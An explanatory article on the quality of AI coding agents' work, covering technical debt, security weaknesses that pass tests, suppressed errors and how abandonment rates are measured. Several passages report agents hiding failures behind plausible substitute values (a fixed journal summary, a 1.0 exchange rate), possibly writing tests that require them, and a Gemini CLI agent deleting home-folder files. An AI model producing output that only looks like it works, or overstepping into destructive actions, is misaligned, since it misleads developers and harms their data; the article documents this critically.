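The agents in the table were also not asked to write tidy code. Their prompt covered only solving the specification and keeping track of dependencies. A second prompt requested clean code and listed habits to avoid, such as heavy nesting, needless error handling and very large functions. With this prompt, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21, close to the human average. The twofold gap between agents and humans is therefore partly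 due to the original prompt and partly due to including weaker models in the average.

GPT 5.5 wrote tidier code when asked to, but it passed every test at 18 checkpoints instead of 29, and each checkpoint cost about 11 percent more. GPT 5.3 Codex passed the same number of checkpoints with either prompt, so the trade-off may not be inevitable. The code started out cleaner, but in most cases it still got worse from one checkpoint to the next. A developer who intends to keep the program should probably ask for clean code and then test it more carefully.

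The study has only indirect evidence of what happens to an established project when its developers start using agents. It compares 321 repositories before and after January 2024. The median repository's erosion rose by 0.014 and its verbosity by 0.002. Erosion was higher after that date in 59 percent of the repositories, and verbosity in 55 percent. Orlanski and colleagues consider this consistent with a small increase in poor code after AI assistance became common.

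Ordinary ageing would explain the increase about as well, since erosion in human projects typically rises by 0.0053 per sampled step, and three such steps add more than 0.014. The date is also a poor marker of agent use, because Anthropic released Claude Code only in 2025, and the comparison doesn't separate projects that adopted agents from those that did not. It shows little visible harm, in projects whose maintainers could reject code they disliked.

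### What maintainers would accept

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four developers who maintain projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written contributions to scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers would refuse to merge roughly half of the patches that pass the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

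Technical debt accounts for only some of these refusals. daily.dev's summary of *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* lists poor code quality, damage to unrelated code, and failure to do the main job. Patches that fail to do the main job are the clearest silent failures. On average, the maintainers' merge rate was 24 percentage points below the automated score, according to the summary.

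OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that some of its tests reject correct patches, and METR's review shows that its tests also accept patches that maintainers would not want. The benchmark's pass rate can therefore understate how many patches are correct and overstate how many are useful.

METR does not present the result as a limit on what agents can do. A human contributor would normally get comments and try again, but the agents had only one attempt, so a patch that needed one small correction counted as rejected. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025. The three established projects in the study may also have stricter standards than a company's internal software.

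Developers can track technical debt in their own projects by running a complexity tool such as Radon and a duplicate-code detector before and after a session. A function that keeps growing across sessions is worth reviewing, whatever its complexity score. For a more direct check, developers can ask the agent to make a small change the project is likely to need, such as adding a second file format for the export, on a throwaway copy and count how many places it has to edit. If adding the format requires changes to the order filter, the total and the column headings, the code has a problem that no test of its current behaviour would show.

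### Security flaws that pass the tests

An insecure program can work as its users expect until someone attacks it. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (September 2026) collects 170 confirmed cases in which an agent's code passed the available checks but still contained a security weakness. The researchers gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks, all running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In some tasks, the agents had to write a secure version of insecure code, and in others they had to repair a real vulnerability from an open-source project. The researchers discarded 20 runs without valid output, which left 1,030.

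They then ran four checks on each result. The first two tested whether the code parsed and whether it passed the functional checks available for the task. The third was Bandit, a scanner that looks for known insecure patterns in Python. The fourth was a risk score, which rose if, for example, user input and a dangerous operation appeared in the same patch. In 252 cases the code passed the first two checks but failed at least one of the others. One researcher read all 252 and dismissed 82 as false alarms. A second independently judged 35 of the cases and agreed with the first on 28.

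| Category | Cases | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 82 (48.2%) | The agent left out a protection that the task called for | It added a length check and renamed variables, but still passed user input to the command shell |
| Introduction | 52 (30.6%) | The agent created a weakness that was not there before | It wrote a secret signing key into the code |
| Inadequacy | 36 (21.2%) | The agent added a protection that an attacker can get around | It compared file paths as plain text |

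Omissions were most common where the fix was to replace an insecure function, such as an outdated encryption method, with a well-known secure one. The researchers suggest that the agent treats the existing code as authoritative and edits around the dangerous call. Of the 52 introductions, 32 were in configuration files. The agent had created some of these files, such as build scripts and settings, without being asked, so a developer who read only the function named in the task would have missed them.

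Inadequate protections are the easiest to mistake for good work. Suppose the bookkeeper downloads exports through a web page, and the developer asks the agent to make sure that nobody can use the page to reach other files. The agent writes:

```python
EXPORTS = "/srv/exports"

def read_export(name):
    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(EXPORTS, name))
    if not path.startswith(EXPORTS):
        raise PermissionError("outside the export folder")
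    with open(path) as f:
        return f.read()
```

The function refuses a request for `../passwords.txt`, which resolves to `/srv/passwords.txt`, so a test of that case passes. But a request for `../exports-private/salaries.csv` resolves to `/srv/exports-private/salaries.csv`, which begins with the same characters as the permitted folder, so the function returns the file. The agent should have compared folders instead of characters, which Python can do with `Path(path).is_relative_to(EXPORTS)`. On the study's risk scale, inadequate protections averaged 17.7, compared with 10.7 for omissions and 8.0 for introductions. The scale is rough, and it doesn't capture the further danger that a reviewer who sees a check in place may assume someone has dealt with the problem.

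In the four frameworks that divide the work among several agents, most failures passed through a reviewing agent, which rarely flagged the weakness. In one case, the planning agent omitted the requirement that the program restrict file paths, the coding agent followed the plan, and the reviewing agent checked only that the feature was complete. Different frameworks also tended to fail in the same way. On 26 tasks, at least three of the seven frameworks left the same type of weakness, and these tasks account for 107 of the 170 cases. All seven used the same model and similar prompts, so it isn't clear from the study which of these was responsible. An agent that reviews its own model's work is still likely to miss some of the same weaknesses.

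Dividing 170 by 1,030 gives about 17 percent, but this is not the rate at which agents write insecure code, because every task involved security and the researchers chose the later tasks to find more examples of patterns they had already noticed. They also tested only one model, which was old and small by 2026 standards. The functional checks ranged from running a task's tests to confirming that the code would import, so "passed" sometimes meant little, and a proper test suite might have caught some of these failures. The study is more useful as a guide to where to look, which is at dangerous calls the agent left in place, at the edges of any new protection, and at every file the agent created.

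### What a scan of real commits counted

Baumann and colleagues studied code from ordinary use. They ran Semgrep, another scanner that searches for insecure patterns, on SWE-chat projects before and after each commit, and counted the findings that appeared or disappeared in the changed files. They then compared commits by who wrote the code. "Vibe coding" is their term for sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the committed lines.

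| Who wrote the code | Findings introduced per 1,000 added lines | Findings fixed per 1,000 added lines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Human and agent together | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Agent almost entirely (vibe coding) | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

Vibe-coded commits therefore introduced about one finding per 2,100 added lines, compared with one per 8,300 for humans alone. When humans and agents wrote the code together, they introduced slightly more findings than humans alone but also fixed more, so the net result was about the same. This suggests that using an agent is less risky than leaving all the code to it. Developers who wrote some lines themselves may have read the agent's lines more closely, or they may have been working on different things.

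Whether a Semgrep finding is a real vulnerability can depend on how the code is used. In one example from the logs, an agent wrote a Python program that inserts a piece of text, `target`, into a command and passes the result to the shell. Anyone who controls that text can run their own commands. This is a serious hole in a public web service, but not in a script that only its author runs, because the author already has full access to the computer. Semgrep flags the code in both cases, and Baumann and colleagues don't report having checked the findings by hand. In the study of 170 failures, manual review dismissed about a third of the flagged cases, although that study used a different scanner and also a risk score.

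One rule produced 33 percent of all the findings. It flags jobs in GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for running automated tasks for a project, when they refer to someone else's code by a label that its owner can later move to different code. This is a risk, but it differs from a security flaw in the program itself, and one short configuration file can trigger the rule several times. People typically set up such jobs when they start a project. If people who vibe-code start more new projects, they would collect more of these findings even if the rest of their code were as safe as anyone's. The published breakdown doesn't split this rule's findings by who wrote the code, so their share of the gap is unknown.

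The projects may also differ in type. A scanner has more to find per line in a web application that takes input from strangers than in a mathematics library. Baumann and colleagues adjusted for project type when they compared costs, but they report no such adjustment for security.

Differences in commit size may also distort the comparison. The rate across all commits is 0.13 findings per 1,000 lines, barely above the human-only rate. If that figure pools all the added lines, vibe-coded commits can contain at most about 6 percent of them, even though vibe coding makes up 41 percent of sessions. Commits in the other two groups would then have to be much larger on average. Very large commits often contain data, copied libraries or machine-generated files, in which a scanner finds little per line. That would lower the human-only rate even if the code humans wrote were no safer.

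Scanners also miss flaws, which could make either group look safer than it is. They are good at detecting dangerous calls, but they may not flag a page that shows every customer an export meant only for the bookkeeper, because they have no record of who should see it. The fourfold difference is a reason to take agent-written code seriously as a security risk, but a fairer comparison could change the size of that difference considerably.

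To check a single change, a developer can scan the project before and after it, as Baumann and colleagues did, so that old warnings don't hide new ones. A person then needs to work out who can control the input in each new finding. For flaws that scanners miss, the developer can write tests that imitate attacks, by requesting a file from a neighbouring folder or opening the export page from an ordinary customer's account.

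### Errors that the code hides

The shop now begins to sell abroad, and the export has to convert every order into euros. The agent writes a function that gets the exchange rate from an outside service:

```python
def euro_rate(currency):
    try:
        return rates.fetch(currency)
    except Exception:
        logger.warning("rate lookup failed")
        return 1.0
```

The `try` block attempts the lookup. If it fails for any reason, the `except` block catches the error and returns 1.0, so the program keeps running and enters an order for 10,000 yen in the spreadsheet as 10,000 euros. The bookkeeper might notice that, but an order for 100 Swiss francs entered as 100 euros is much harder to spot because the number looks reasonable. The only record of the failure is a line in a log that the bookkeeper never reads.

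This failure can pass every check described so far, because the service is working on the day the agent writes the code. The tests pass, the old and new exports agree, and the report is accurate. The first wrong number may appear months later.

DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, repeatedly saw this habit while building more than 15 applications with five coding agents and app-building tools, including Claude, Cursor and Replit. It sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns and highlights error suppression as one of its main findings. In a journal app, a button was supposed to summarize the day's entry. The agent had used a placeholder instead of asking for a real key to the AI service, so every request failed. The app then displayed a fixed sentence that began "Today was a good day", whatever the user had written. In another version of the failure, the app logged the error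 in the developer console and showed the user "Generating…" indefinitely.

According to DAPLab, agents prioritize code that runs over code that is correct. A plausible explanation is that when a program crashes, the harness returns the error to the model, which then tries to get rid of it. The model can do this by fixing the cause or by catching the exception and returning something harmless-looking, and the agent's next test run may look the same either way. The fixed sentence in the journal app avoids an error and also fills the space where a summary should be.

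Some fallbacks are reasonable. If a shop's website can't load a customer's profile picture, a grey outline is better than an error page, because nobody will mistake the outline for a real photo. A fallback becomes a problem when the substitute looks like real data. Someone reading the spreadsheet can't tell whether an exchange rate of 1.0 came from the service or from the fallback code. An empty cell marked "rate unavailable" would let the bookkeeper finish the rest of the month without being misled.

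DAPLab gives no rates, so its work shows that the habit exists but not how common it is. It tested the tools in November 2025, when at least two of them ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it was looking for failures. SlopCodeBench includes newer models, such as GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Some of its hidden tests check whether a program responds correctly when something goes wrong. Across all the models, the pass rate on these tests fell from 80.1 percent at the start of a problem to 62.2 percent at the end, while the rate on its detailed tests of normal behaviour fell only from 62.7 to 57.7 percent. Error handling seems to suffer more than ordinary features as a program grows. But the tests don't distinguish a swallowed error from a crash or a badly worded message, so they can't show whether newer models invent values more or less often than older ones.

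Hidden errors are among the easier problems to search for because they leave recognisable patterns in the code. A developer can search the agent's changes for every place that catches an exception, then check what the program returns there and whether a user could mistake it for a real result. Broad handlers like `except Exception` are the most suspect, since they also catch errors the agent didn't anticipate, such as a misspelled function name. Hard-coded values that look like keys, prices, rates or names are also worth searching for.

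Reading will miss some cases, so it also helps to break things on purpose. The test below replaces the rate service with one that always fails, and requires the export to stop:

```python
def test_export_stops_without_a_rate(monkeypatch):
    def unavailable(currency):
        raise ConnectionError("rate service is down")

    monkeypatch.setattr(rates, "fetch", unavailable)
    with pytest.raises(ConnectionError):
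        export_month("2026-03")
```

If March includes a foreign order, the agent's version fails this test, because it writes the spreadsheet with a rate of 1.0 without warning. One such test for each outside service, database and file the program depends on would cover the most likely cases. The developer should decide what each test expects, since an agent that uses 1.0 as a default may write a test that requires it.

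## How often sessions are abandoned, and what each figure counts

An abandoned session is one that someone gives up without a usable result, for example because the agent gets stuck or starts on the wrong thing. Published figures for such sessions range from 5 to 26 percent, but they are percentages of different things. A further figure of 8 percent, from a study of GitHub Copilot, probably counts failed operations rather than abandoned sessions.

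### Sessions that hit trouble

The largest sample with a stated definition of abandonment comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of Anthropic's own models, to answer fixed questions about each transcript. To protect privacy, they saw only totals across many users, not the transcripts themselves.

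The model rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user or Claude tended to correct the other. The rating describes the user's expertise in the task, not their profession. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can say exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

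The model also judged whether the person succeeded, partly succeeded, failed or had no clear goal. It scored the evidence of problems, such as errors, failed tests, repeated attempts at the same thing or complaints from the user. A session "hit trouble" if this score was above 3. Anthropic calls a session that hit trouble abandoned if the model judged it a failure and the agent wrote no code.

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
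|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success, troubled sessions | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success, troubled sessions | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned, troubled sessions | 19% | 5–7% |

The 5 to 7 percent also covers users rated between novice and intermediate. All the percentages are adjusted to compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of occupation.

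A session can count as abandoned even if nobody walked away from it. The developer may have worked with the agent for hours and stopped only when there was nothing left to try. The task may also have needed no code. About 17 percent of sessions were for operating software, 14 percent for planning or exploring, and 13 percent for analysis or prose. A session in which the agent fails to restart a server may count as abandoned, although a successful restart might not have produced any code either.

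The definition also leaves out every failed session in which the agent wrote code. Suppose the agent rewrites the shop's export three times, the tests keep failing, and the developer throws everything away and does the job by hand. Most people would call that session abandoned, but it doesn't count under this definition.

The table gives a rough idea of how many failures this excludes. About 40 percent of novices' troubled sessions did not reach even partial success. Subtracting the 19 percent that were abandoned leaves about 21 percent that failed after the agent had written code. For intermediate users and above, the same subtraction leaves 12 to 15 percent. The definition therefore misses about half of novices' failures in troubled sessions, and roughly two-thirds or more of everyone else's. It also exaggerates the difference between the groups, because novices abandoned troubled sessions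 about three times as often as others but failed after code was written less than twice as often.

Wrong code that nobody notices is missing for another reason, because the model would probably judge the session a success.

The sample covers only interactive sessions in the terminal, on Claude's website or in its desktop app. Anthropic excluded third-party code editors, programs that other developers build on Claude Code, and "headless" runs, in which a person or a program sends one prompt and waits for the result. Anthropic describes non-interactive use as a substantial share of activity. In that kind of use, there may be nobody watching while the agent works, so a person can give up only by discarding the result afterwards or never looking at it. Agents in GitHub's cloud often work this way, and they can do a lot before anyone checks. They averaged 45.6 tool calls per session in the logs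 that Richards and colleagues collected.

### From troubled sessions to all sessions

The 19 percent is easy to misquote as the share of all novice sessions that end abandoned. To get that share, it has to be multiplied by the share of novice sessions that hit trouble:

abandoned share of all sessions = share that hit trouble × share of troubled sessions abandoned

The main text of Anthropic's study does not give the share of novice sessions that hit trouble. It reports only that experts hit trouble less often. If the share were 10 percent, an invented figure, then 1.9 percent of all novice sessions would hit trouble and be abandoned (0.10 × 0.19 = 0.019). If it were 40 percent, also invented, 7.6 percent would.

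The other published figures do set an upper limit on the share of all sessions that were abandoned. Of all novice sessions, 23 percent failed to reach even partial success. In troubled sessions, abandonment accounted for 19 of every 40 failures. If every failed novice session had also hit trouble, about 11 percent of all novice sessions (23 × 19 ÷ 40) would have been abandoned. For intermediate users and above, the same calculation gives at most about 3 percent. The true figures are lower if some sessions failed without strong evidence of trouble.

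These upper limits are approximate because they are based on rounded and adjusted percentages. They also exclude the 7.7 percent of sessions without a clear goal, some of which people may have closed before explaining what they wanted. Still, abandonment in this narrow sense seems to affect a small minority of sessions, even among novices.

Anthropic also points out that novices may be getting stuck on routine problems and experts on hard ones, which complicates the comparison between them. It estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace and used that price as a stand-in for complexity. The average price for troubled sessions roughly doubled from the bottom of the expertise scale to the top.

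This could skew the result in either direction. Hard problems should make experts fail more often, which would hide part of their advantage. But people may persist longer when the work is worth more, which would lower experts' abandonment rate even if they were no more skilled. The adjustment for estimated value removes some of the effect, though the price estimates are coarse.

Abandonment could also affect the expertise rating, because the same model judged both from the same transcript. A person who leaves after two vague messages has had little chance to show what they know, and may get a low rating as a result. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifications depend on how a model reads the transcript, and that many sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable check. The difference between 19 percent and 5 to 7 percent is therefore weak evidence that teaching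 novices more would lead them to abandon fewer sessions.

### Why unverified sessions are not failures

The gap between verified and partial success can be misread in a similar way. A session counts as a verified success only if the model judges that the user achieved their goal and finds at least one hard sign of it, such as a commit or pull request that matches the work, passing tests, or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices reached verified success in 15 percent of sessions and at least partial success in 77 percent.

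The 62 percentage points in between are partial successes and full successes that left no hard evidence. For example, a developer may ask which file creates the monthly export, read the answer and close the window, leaving no commit or test and perhaps no thanks. The gap is also large in sessions that changed code, where people in software occupations reached verified success 34 percent of the time and at least partial success 89 percent of the time.

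Users' habits also affect the verified rate. Managers had the highest rate of any large occupation in these sessions, slightly above software engineers. Anthropic suggests that managing people may be good practice for directing an agent, and that managers may be more likely to say when they have got what they asked for.

The study's closest measure to a failure rate is the share of sessions without even partial success, which is 23 percent for novices and 8 or 9 percent for intermediate users and above. The share with verified success could be higher than the share with correct work. For example, the export that overlooks the misspelled orders would count as a verified success because it passes all fourteen tests and ends in a commit.

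### One team's figure of 26 percent

In March 2026, a team of six released Rudel, a tool that collects and analyses Claude Code sessions. Its *Show HN* launch post on the forum Hacker News reported that 26 percent of the team's 1,573 sessions (about 409) were abandoned, most of them within 60 seconds.

The team's longer article, *AI Coding Agent Analytics*, says that the whole 26 percent of sessions were abandoned in the first 60 seconds, by users who gave up before the agent got started. But in the launch post's version, the share abandoned in the first minute could be anything from just over 13 percent to nearly 26 percent.

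Neither text defines "abandoned". One reader of the launch post asked what counted as abandoned, and how the team knew that the user had not simply got what they wanted. The tool's source code is public, but the sessions are private, so outsiders cannot check how often the label was correct.

Rudel's sample is also narrow. It covers three months of sessions from six people: four engineers, a data and business specialist, and a design engineer. Each contributed very roughly 260 sessions. If one of them closed half of their sessions in the first minute, that alone would add about eight percentage points to the overall abandonment rate.

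A fault in the team's setup may have caused some of the abandoned sessions. According to *AI Coding Agent Analytics*, the team had spent weeks writing "skills", sets of instructions for particular jobs, but the agent loaded them in only 4 percent of sessions. A change to one configuration file raised this to 61 percent. The team blames bad configuration for many of the early exits. If that is right, the 26 percent partly reflects a problem that the team has since reduced and other teams may never have had.

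The team also had an interest in reporting a high rate of wasted sessions, because it was launching a tool to find them and a high rate would give readers a reason to install it. The article ends by inviting readers to try the free tool, and says it helped raise the team's rate of completed tasks by 10 percent, as measured by the tool itself. This is a reason to want the definition before repeating the rate of wasted sessions, though it doesn't suggest that the team made up the data.

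Developers can end a session within a minute without giving up on the task, and those who replied to Rudel's post described several reasons for doing so. Some open a separate session for each small task, because unrelated material in a long conversation can distract the agent. Others open one for a side question and close it once they have the answer. One developer often exits to fix a missing access token or some other forgotten setting, then starts again.

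Another reply describes a less harmless case, in which the agent works for a minute, uses up much of its context and comes back with the wrong questions, so the developer closes the session and tries a different prompt. The agent's poor work caused the abandonment, but the developer has lost only a minute and is still working on the task. If the second prompt works, a count of sessions would record one abandonment and one success for what a count of tasks would record as a single success in two attempts.

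### The 8 percent in Copilot's records

*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.5 million sessions from 3.2 million Copilot users in the United States during the first week of June 2026. The researchers studied how to run the servers behind coding agents efficiently, so they measured properties including timing, text volume and how often stored results could be reused. The logs from this Microsoft study remain unpublished, but the researchers plan to release a sanitised version.

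The 8 percent figure appears in a passage about sessions that switch from one model to another. The "non-success rate" was 36 percent before a switch, compared with a baseline of 8 percent. Liu and colleagues conclude that most switches are reactions to errors or usage limits.

The researchers don't define non-success. Their records contain a success or failure status for every model call and tool call, so the 8 percent is most likely the share of calls, or perhaps turns, that ended in an error. A turn is one request from the user and everything the agent does in response. A model call that failed because the service was busy would count, even if a second attempt worked. The researchers list the lack of quality signals as a limitation. Reading the figure as "8 percent of Copilot sessions fail" would therefore change both the unit counted and the meaning of failure.

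In the same study, about 9 percent of turns involved repeated tool failures and retries, and these turns had a median of 36 model calls. Many may still have ended well. Liu and colleagues note that failed commands often produce the information an agent needs to continue, as the crash in the export example did.

In the same records, the median session lasted 4.2 minutes and had three turns, but some users left a session overnight and resumed it the next day. This makes it hard to tell, without reading the conversation, whether an inactive session is finished, abandoned or paused. The researchers apparently also had records of users cancelling turns, since they used these to help predict idle time, but they don't report how often users did this.

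In these records, the median turn took 63 seconds, and about a fifth of turns were a single model reply with no tool use. A session that ends within a minute could therefore be a quick question and its answer, or one that the user stopped before the agent finished its first piece of work.

Only 6 percent of Copilot sessions had a single turn. If Copilot's users gave up within a minute as often as Rudel's team, more sessions would probably have ended after one turn. Either the team's rate does not apply to other developers, or people who use Copilot in an editor keep one session open for several small tasks. If the second explanation is right, the two datasets count different things as a "session".

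### Why the figures cannot be averaged

In *Pairing Matters* (2026), a benchmark study, reviewers sorted 1,100 unsuccessful runs of lightweight coding agents by what went wrong. In 35.1 percent, the agent looped without making progress or used up its budget. In 32.9 percent, it produced a wrong or incomplete fix. A developer watching the first kind of run would probably abandon it, but might keep the result of the second. The percentages are approximate, since the reviewers agreed on 784 of the 1,100 runs, and they don't measure how often agents fail overall.

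| Source | Period | Sample | What counts | Share of what | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2025 to April 2026 | About 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions | A model judged the session a failure, and the agent wrote no code | Novices' sessions that hit trouble | 19% |
| Anthropic | The same | The same | The same | Everyone else's sessions that hit trouble | 5–7% |
| Rudel | Three months to March 2026 | 1,573 Claude Code sessions from a team of six | "Abandoned", without a definition | All the team's sessions | 26% |
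| Liu and colleagues | First week of June 2026 | 13.5 million Copilot sessions | "Non-success", without a definition | Probably model calls or turns | 8% |
| *Pairing Matters* | Published October 2026 | 1,100 failed benchmark runs | No progress, or budget used up | Failed runs | 35.1% |

The average of 19, 26 and 8 percent, about 18 percent, doesn't describe any group of sessions. Weighting the average by sample size would make it worse, because the 8 percent comes from by far the largest sample and probably doesn't measure abandonment.

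Even on a common base, the figures could count different sessions as abandoned, because their definitions differ. The table below applies two rules to five hypothetical sessions about the shop's export. The last column uses a stand-in for a time-based rule, because the actual rule behind the 26 percent is not in either of the team's texts.

| What happens | Does the developer give up? | Abandoned by Anthropic's definition? | Over within a minute? |
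|---|---|---|---|
| The developer asks which file creates the export, reads the answer and leaves | No | No | Yes |
| The agent starts on the wrong project, and the developer stops it after 30 seconds and tries again | On the session, but not the task | Probably not, because there is little evidence of trouble | Yes |
| The agent spends an hour failing to connect to the order database and writes no code | Yes | Yes | No |
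| The agent rewrites the export three times, and the developer discards all of it | Yes | No, because the agent wrote code | No |
| The agent misses the misspelled orders and commits the change | No | No | No |

The two rules count none of the same sessions. Both miss the fourth session, which may be the worst failure the developer knows about. The fifth is a silent failure that no measure of abandonment would find, because the developer kept the work.

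A company that wants its own figure would do better to count tasks than sessions. It could choose a period, such as two days, and record whether each task produced a usable result in that time, however many sessions it took. Someone should also read a sample of the shortest sessions before labelling them. Even then, the count would depend on which results developers believed were usable.

### Why developers give up

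*AI Coding Agent Analytics* gives two common reasons for leaving early. Sometimes the agent does something clearly wrong in the first few seconds, and the user decides that starting again will be faster than correcting it. At other times, the user sees that the agent hasn't loaded the tools or instructions it needs. The team also found that a session almost never recovers if the agent makes a mistake in the first two minutes and doesn't correct itself. They give no numbers for this, and their habit of stopping such sessions would tend to confirm the pattern, since a closed session can't recover.

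Benchmark runs, where no developer intervenes, give better evidence that stopping can be sensible. Zhao and colleagues found that most failed runs continued long after success was out of reach. Once an agent had settled on a wrong diagnosis, further attempts at a repair were unlikely to help. A recovery attempt that took much longer than successful ones usually do was also a bad sign. The researchers could identify when a run had become unrecoverable only by looking back over all of it, so a developer watching live would sometimes stop too early. Even so, a low abandonment rate is not always good, because people may be spending too long on sessions that are unlikely to succeed.

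Some developers don't expect to keep every attempt. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) covers 7,581 pull requests by Copilot, with a close reading of 20. Developers often assigned the same issue to the agent several times to explore possible solutions. If a developer compares three attempts and keeps one, the other two are unused, but they helped with the choice. Twenty pull requests are too few to show how common this is.

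Developers may also give up because they can't get back to a working state. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) looked for public reports of people using recovery features in real work. The review, from November 2026, covers 26 coding agents, 12 more general platforms for running agents, and 12 research systems. It found 128 reports, none of them about the research systems. Only 19 of the reports described a full recovery, while 54 described a partial one, 45 a failure, and 10 were unclear.

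The two features that developers would most naturally turn to did worst. Resuming an interrupted session from a saved point fully worked in one of 27 reports, and undoing the agent's changes fully worked in one of 15. Sometimes the feature worked as intended and the user still lost something. A user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit and lost their own uncommitted work as well. In Kilo Code, the undo command reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its helper agents. Features that ask for permission can fail too. A Gemini CLI user chose "allow always" while a package installation was stuck, and the agent then ran a command that deleted files in their home folders.

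These figures don't measure how often agents succeed, because in 98 of the 128 cases the only evidence from users was GitHub issues, which people usually file when something breaks. Someone who undoes a bad edit and carries on has little reason to file one. Hapuarachchi also recorded at most one outcome for each combination of product and feature, so the 128 cases do not represent typical attempts. AI models did most of the labelling, though Hapuarachchi then checked every final label against its evidence.

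For comparison, in Anthropic's study, novices reached at least partial success in 60 percent of their troubled sessions, and intermediate users and above did so in about 80 percent. That sample includes people who solved their problem without telling anyone. It also covers any kind of trouble, including a single failed test, which is much easier to recover from than deleted files.

The bias also makes the comparison between features uncertain. Logs of the agent's actions had the best results, with seven full recoveries and no outright failures in 25 reports, because they let users work out what had gone wrong and repair it. But people who have diagnosed a problem may be more likely to write about it and will mention the log they used, while people who successfully undo a change don't leave such a report.

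The examples still suggest a simple precaution, which is for developers to commit their own work before the agent starts. If the session goes wrong, they can return to that commit without relying on the agent's undo command. If they also save the log, they can tell the agent in the next session what has already failed. Neither step would restore files outside the project, so an agent that can delete those needs tighter permissions or a separate environment.

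## Interruptions, unmerged pull requests and code that is never committed

If a developer throws away an agent's three rewrites of the export and does the job by hand, the session is not abandoned by Anthropic's definition, because the agent wrote code. The rejected work may still leave traces. The session log contains the developer's objections, the project's history shows how many of the agent's lines were committed, and GitHub records whether anyone merged the pull request, if there was one. All of these records also include events that have little to do with failure.

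### Objections during a session

According to the SWE-chat website, developers pushed back in 45.7 percent of the Claude Code turns analysed in the September release. They either pushed back or interrupted the agent in 50.2 percent.

Pushback includes corrections, which Baumann and colleagues define broadly, so the amount of pushback doesn't show that the agent fails half the time. Corrections include supplying missing information and changing one's mind, as in their example "on second thought, skip the tests". "Change the button color to blue" counts as ordinary progress, so the label can depend on whether the developer starts with a word like "actually".

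Two sessions on the website show that the label covers very different cases. In one, a developer asks for a short random identifier in a job's name, tells the agent not to create a separate function for it, and then asks for a different default job name. The agent does what the developer wants each time, and the requests are matters of taste. In the other, a developer complains that a list of cards appears too slowly. The agent adjusts the delay between cards, but the slow part is the animation of the container around them. It keeps changing the wrong setting even after the developer explains this, and the session ends without a commit.

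Much pushback seems to be of the milder kind. Tang and colleagues found about 5 breakdowns per 100 user messages in command-line sessions, many of them from SWE-chat's first release. In that release, developers pushed back in 39 percent of Claude Code turns. The units differ, since one breakdown can draw several complaints, but that is unlikely to explain a nearly eightfold gap.

The labels are also fairly rough. The language model that assigned them matched human labels on 79 of 100 test messages when the task was only to separate pushback from everything else, while two people labelling independently had agreed on 94 percent. Work on user interfaces had one of the highest pushback rates of any topic, at 74 percent, perhaps because people find it hard to describe a layout before they have seen one.

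The pushback rate shows that developers often need to send another message to get what they want. It can't be used to measure how often the agent was wrong, and it leaves out any faults the developer overlooked.

### Interruptions and questions

Developers often interrupt an agent before it has done any damage, so an interruption can be a weaker objection than it looks. In 32 percent of interrupted turns in SWE-chat's first release, the agent's last action was to leave plan mode, in which it works out a plan without editing files. The developer had probably read the plan and wanted something else.

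Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people interrupt Claude Code more as they gain experience. Users with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9 percent. The share of sessions in which users let it take every action without asking permission also rose with experience, from roughly 20 percent among newer users to more than 40 percent among those with about 750 sessions.

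Anthropic explains the two trends together. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they have less need to interrupt than users who let the agent run and have to stop it when it goes wrong. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. The interruption rate can therefore rise because users supervise the agent differently, even if the quality of its work hasn't changed.

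Claude also classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32 percent, the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7 percent the user already had enough help to carry on alone, in another 7 percent they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5 percent they had changed their requirements. So for at least roughly a fifth of interruptions, the reason is little indication of whether the agent had failed. Anthropic could not check these labels against the underlying sessions.

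In SWE-chat, agents asked for clarification in 3.4 percent of turns, somewhat less often than developers interrupted them, whereas Anthropic found that Claude asked more often than people interrupted, especially on complex tasks. Part of the difference may come from what counts as asking. SWE-chat's example of clarification is Claude Code's dedicated question tool, so its count may miss questions at the end of ordinary messages. Anthropic lists broader reasons for stopping, including gathering test results (21 percent) and requesting missing credentials (12 percent). Anthropic also warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, so a higher rate of questions isn't necessarily better.

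### Code that never reaches a commit

To find out how much of an agent's code developers keep, Baumann and colleagues replay every edit the agent made, in order, and mark each line as either the agent's or already present. They then compare the result with the developer's commit. This gives two ratios:

coding efficiency = agent lines in the commit ÷ all lines the agent produced

code survival rate = agent lines in the commit ÷ agent lines left after its own rewrites

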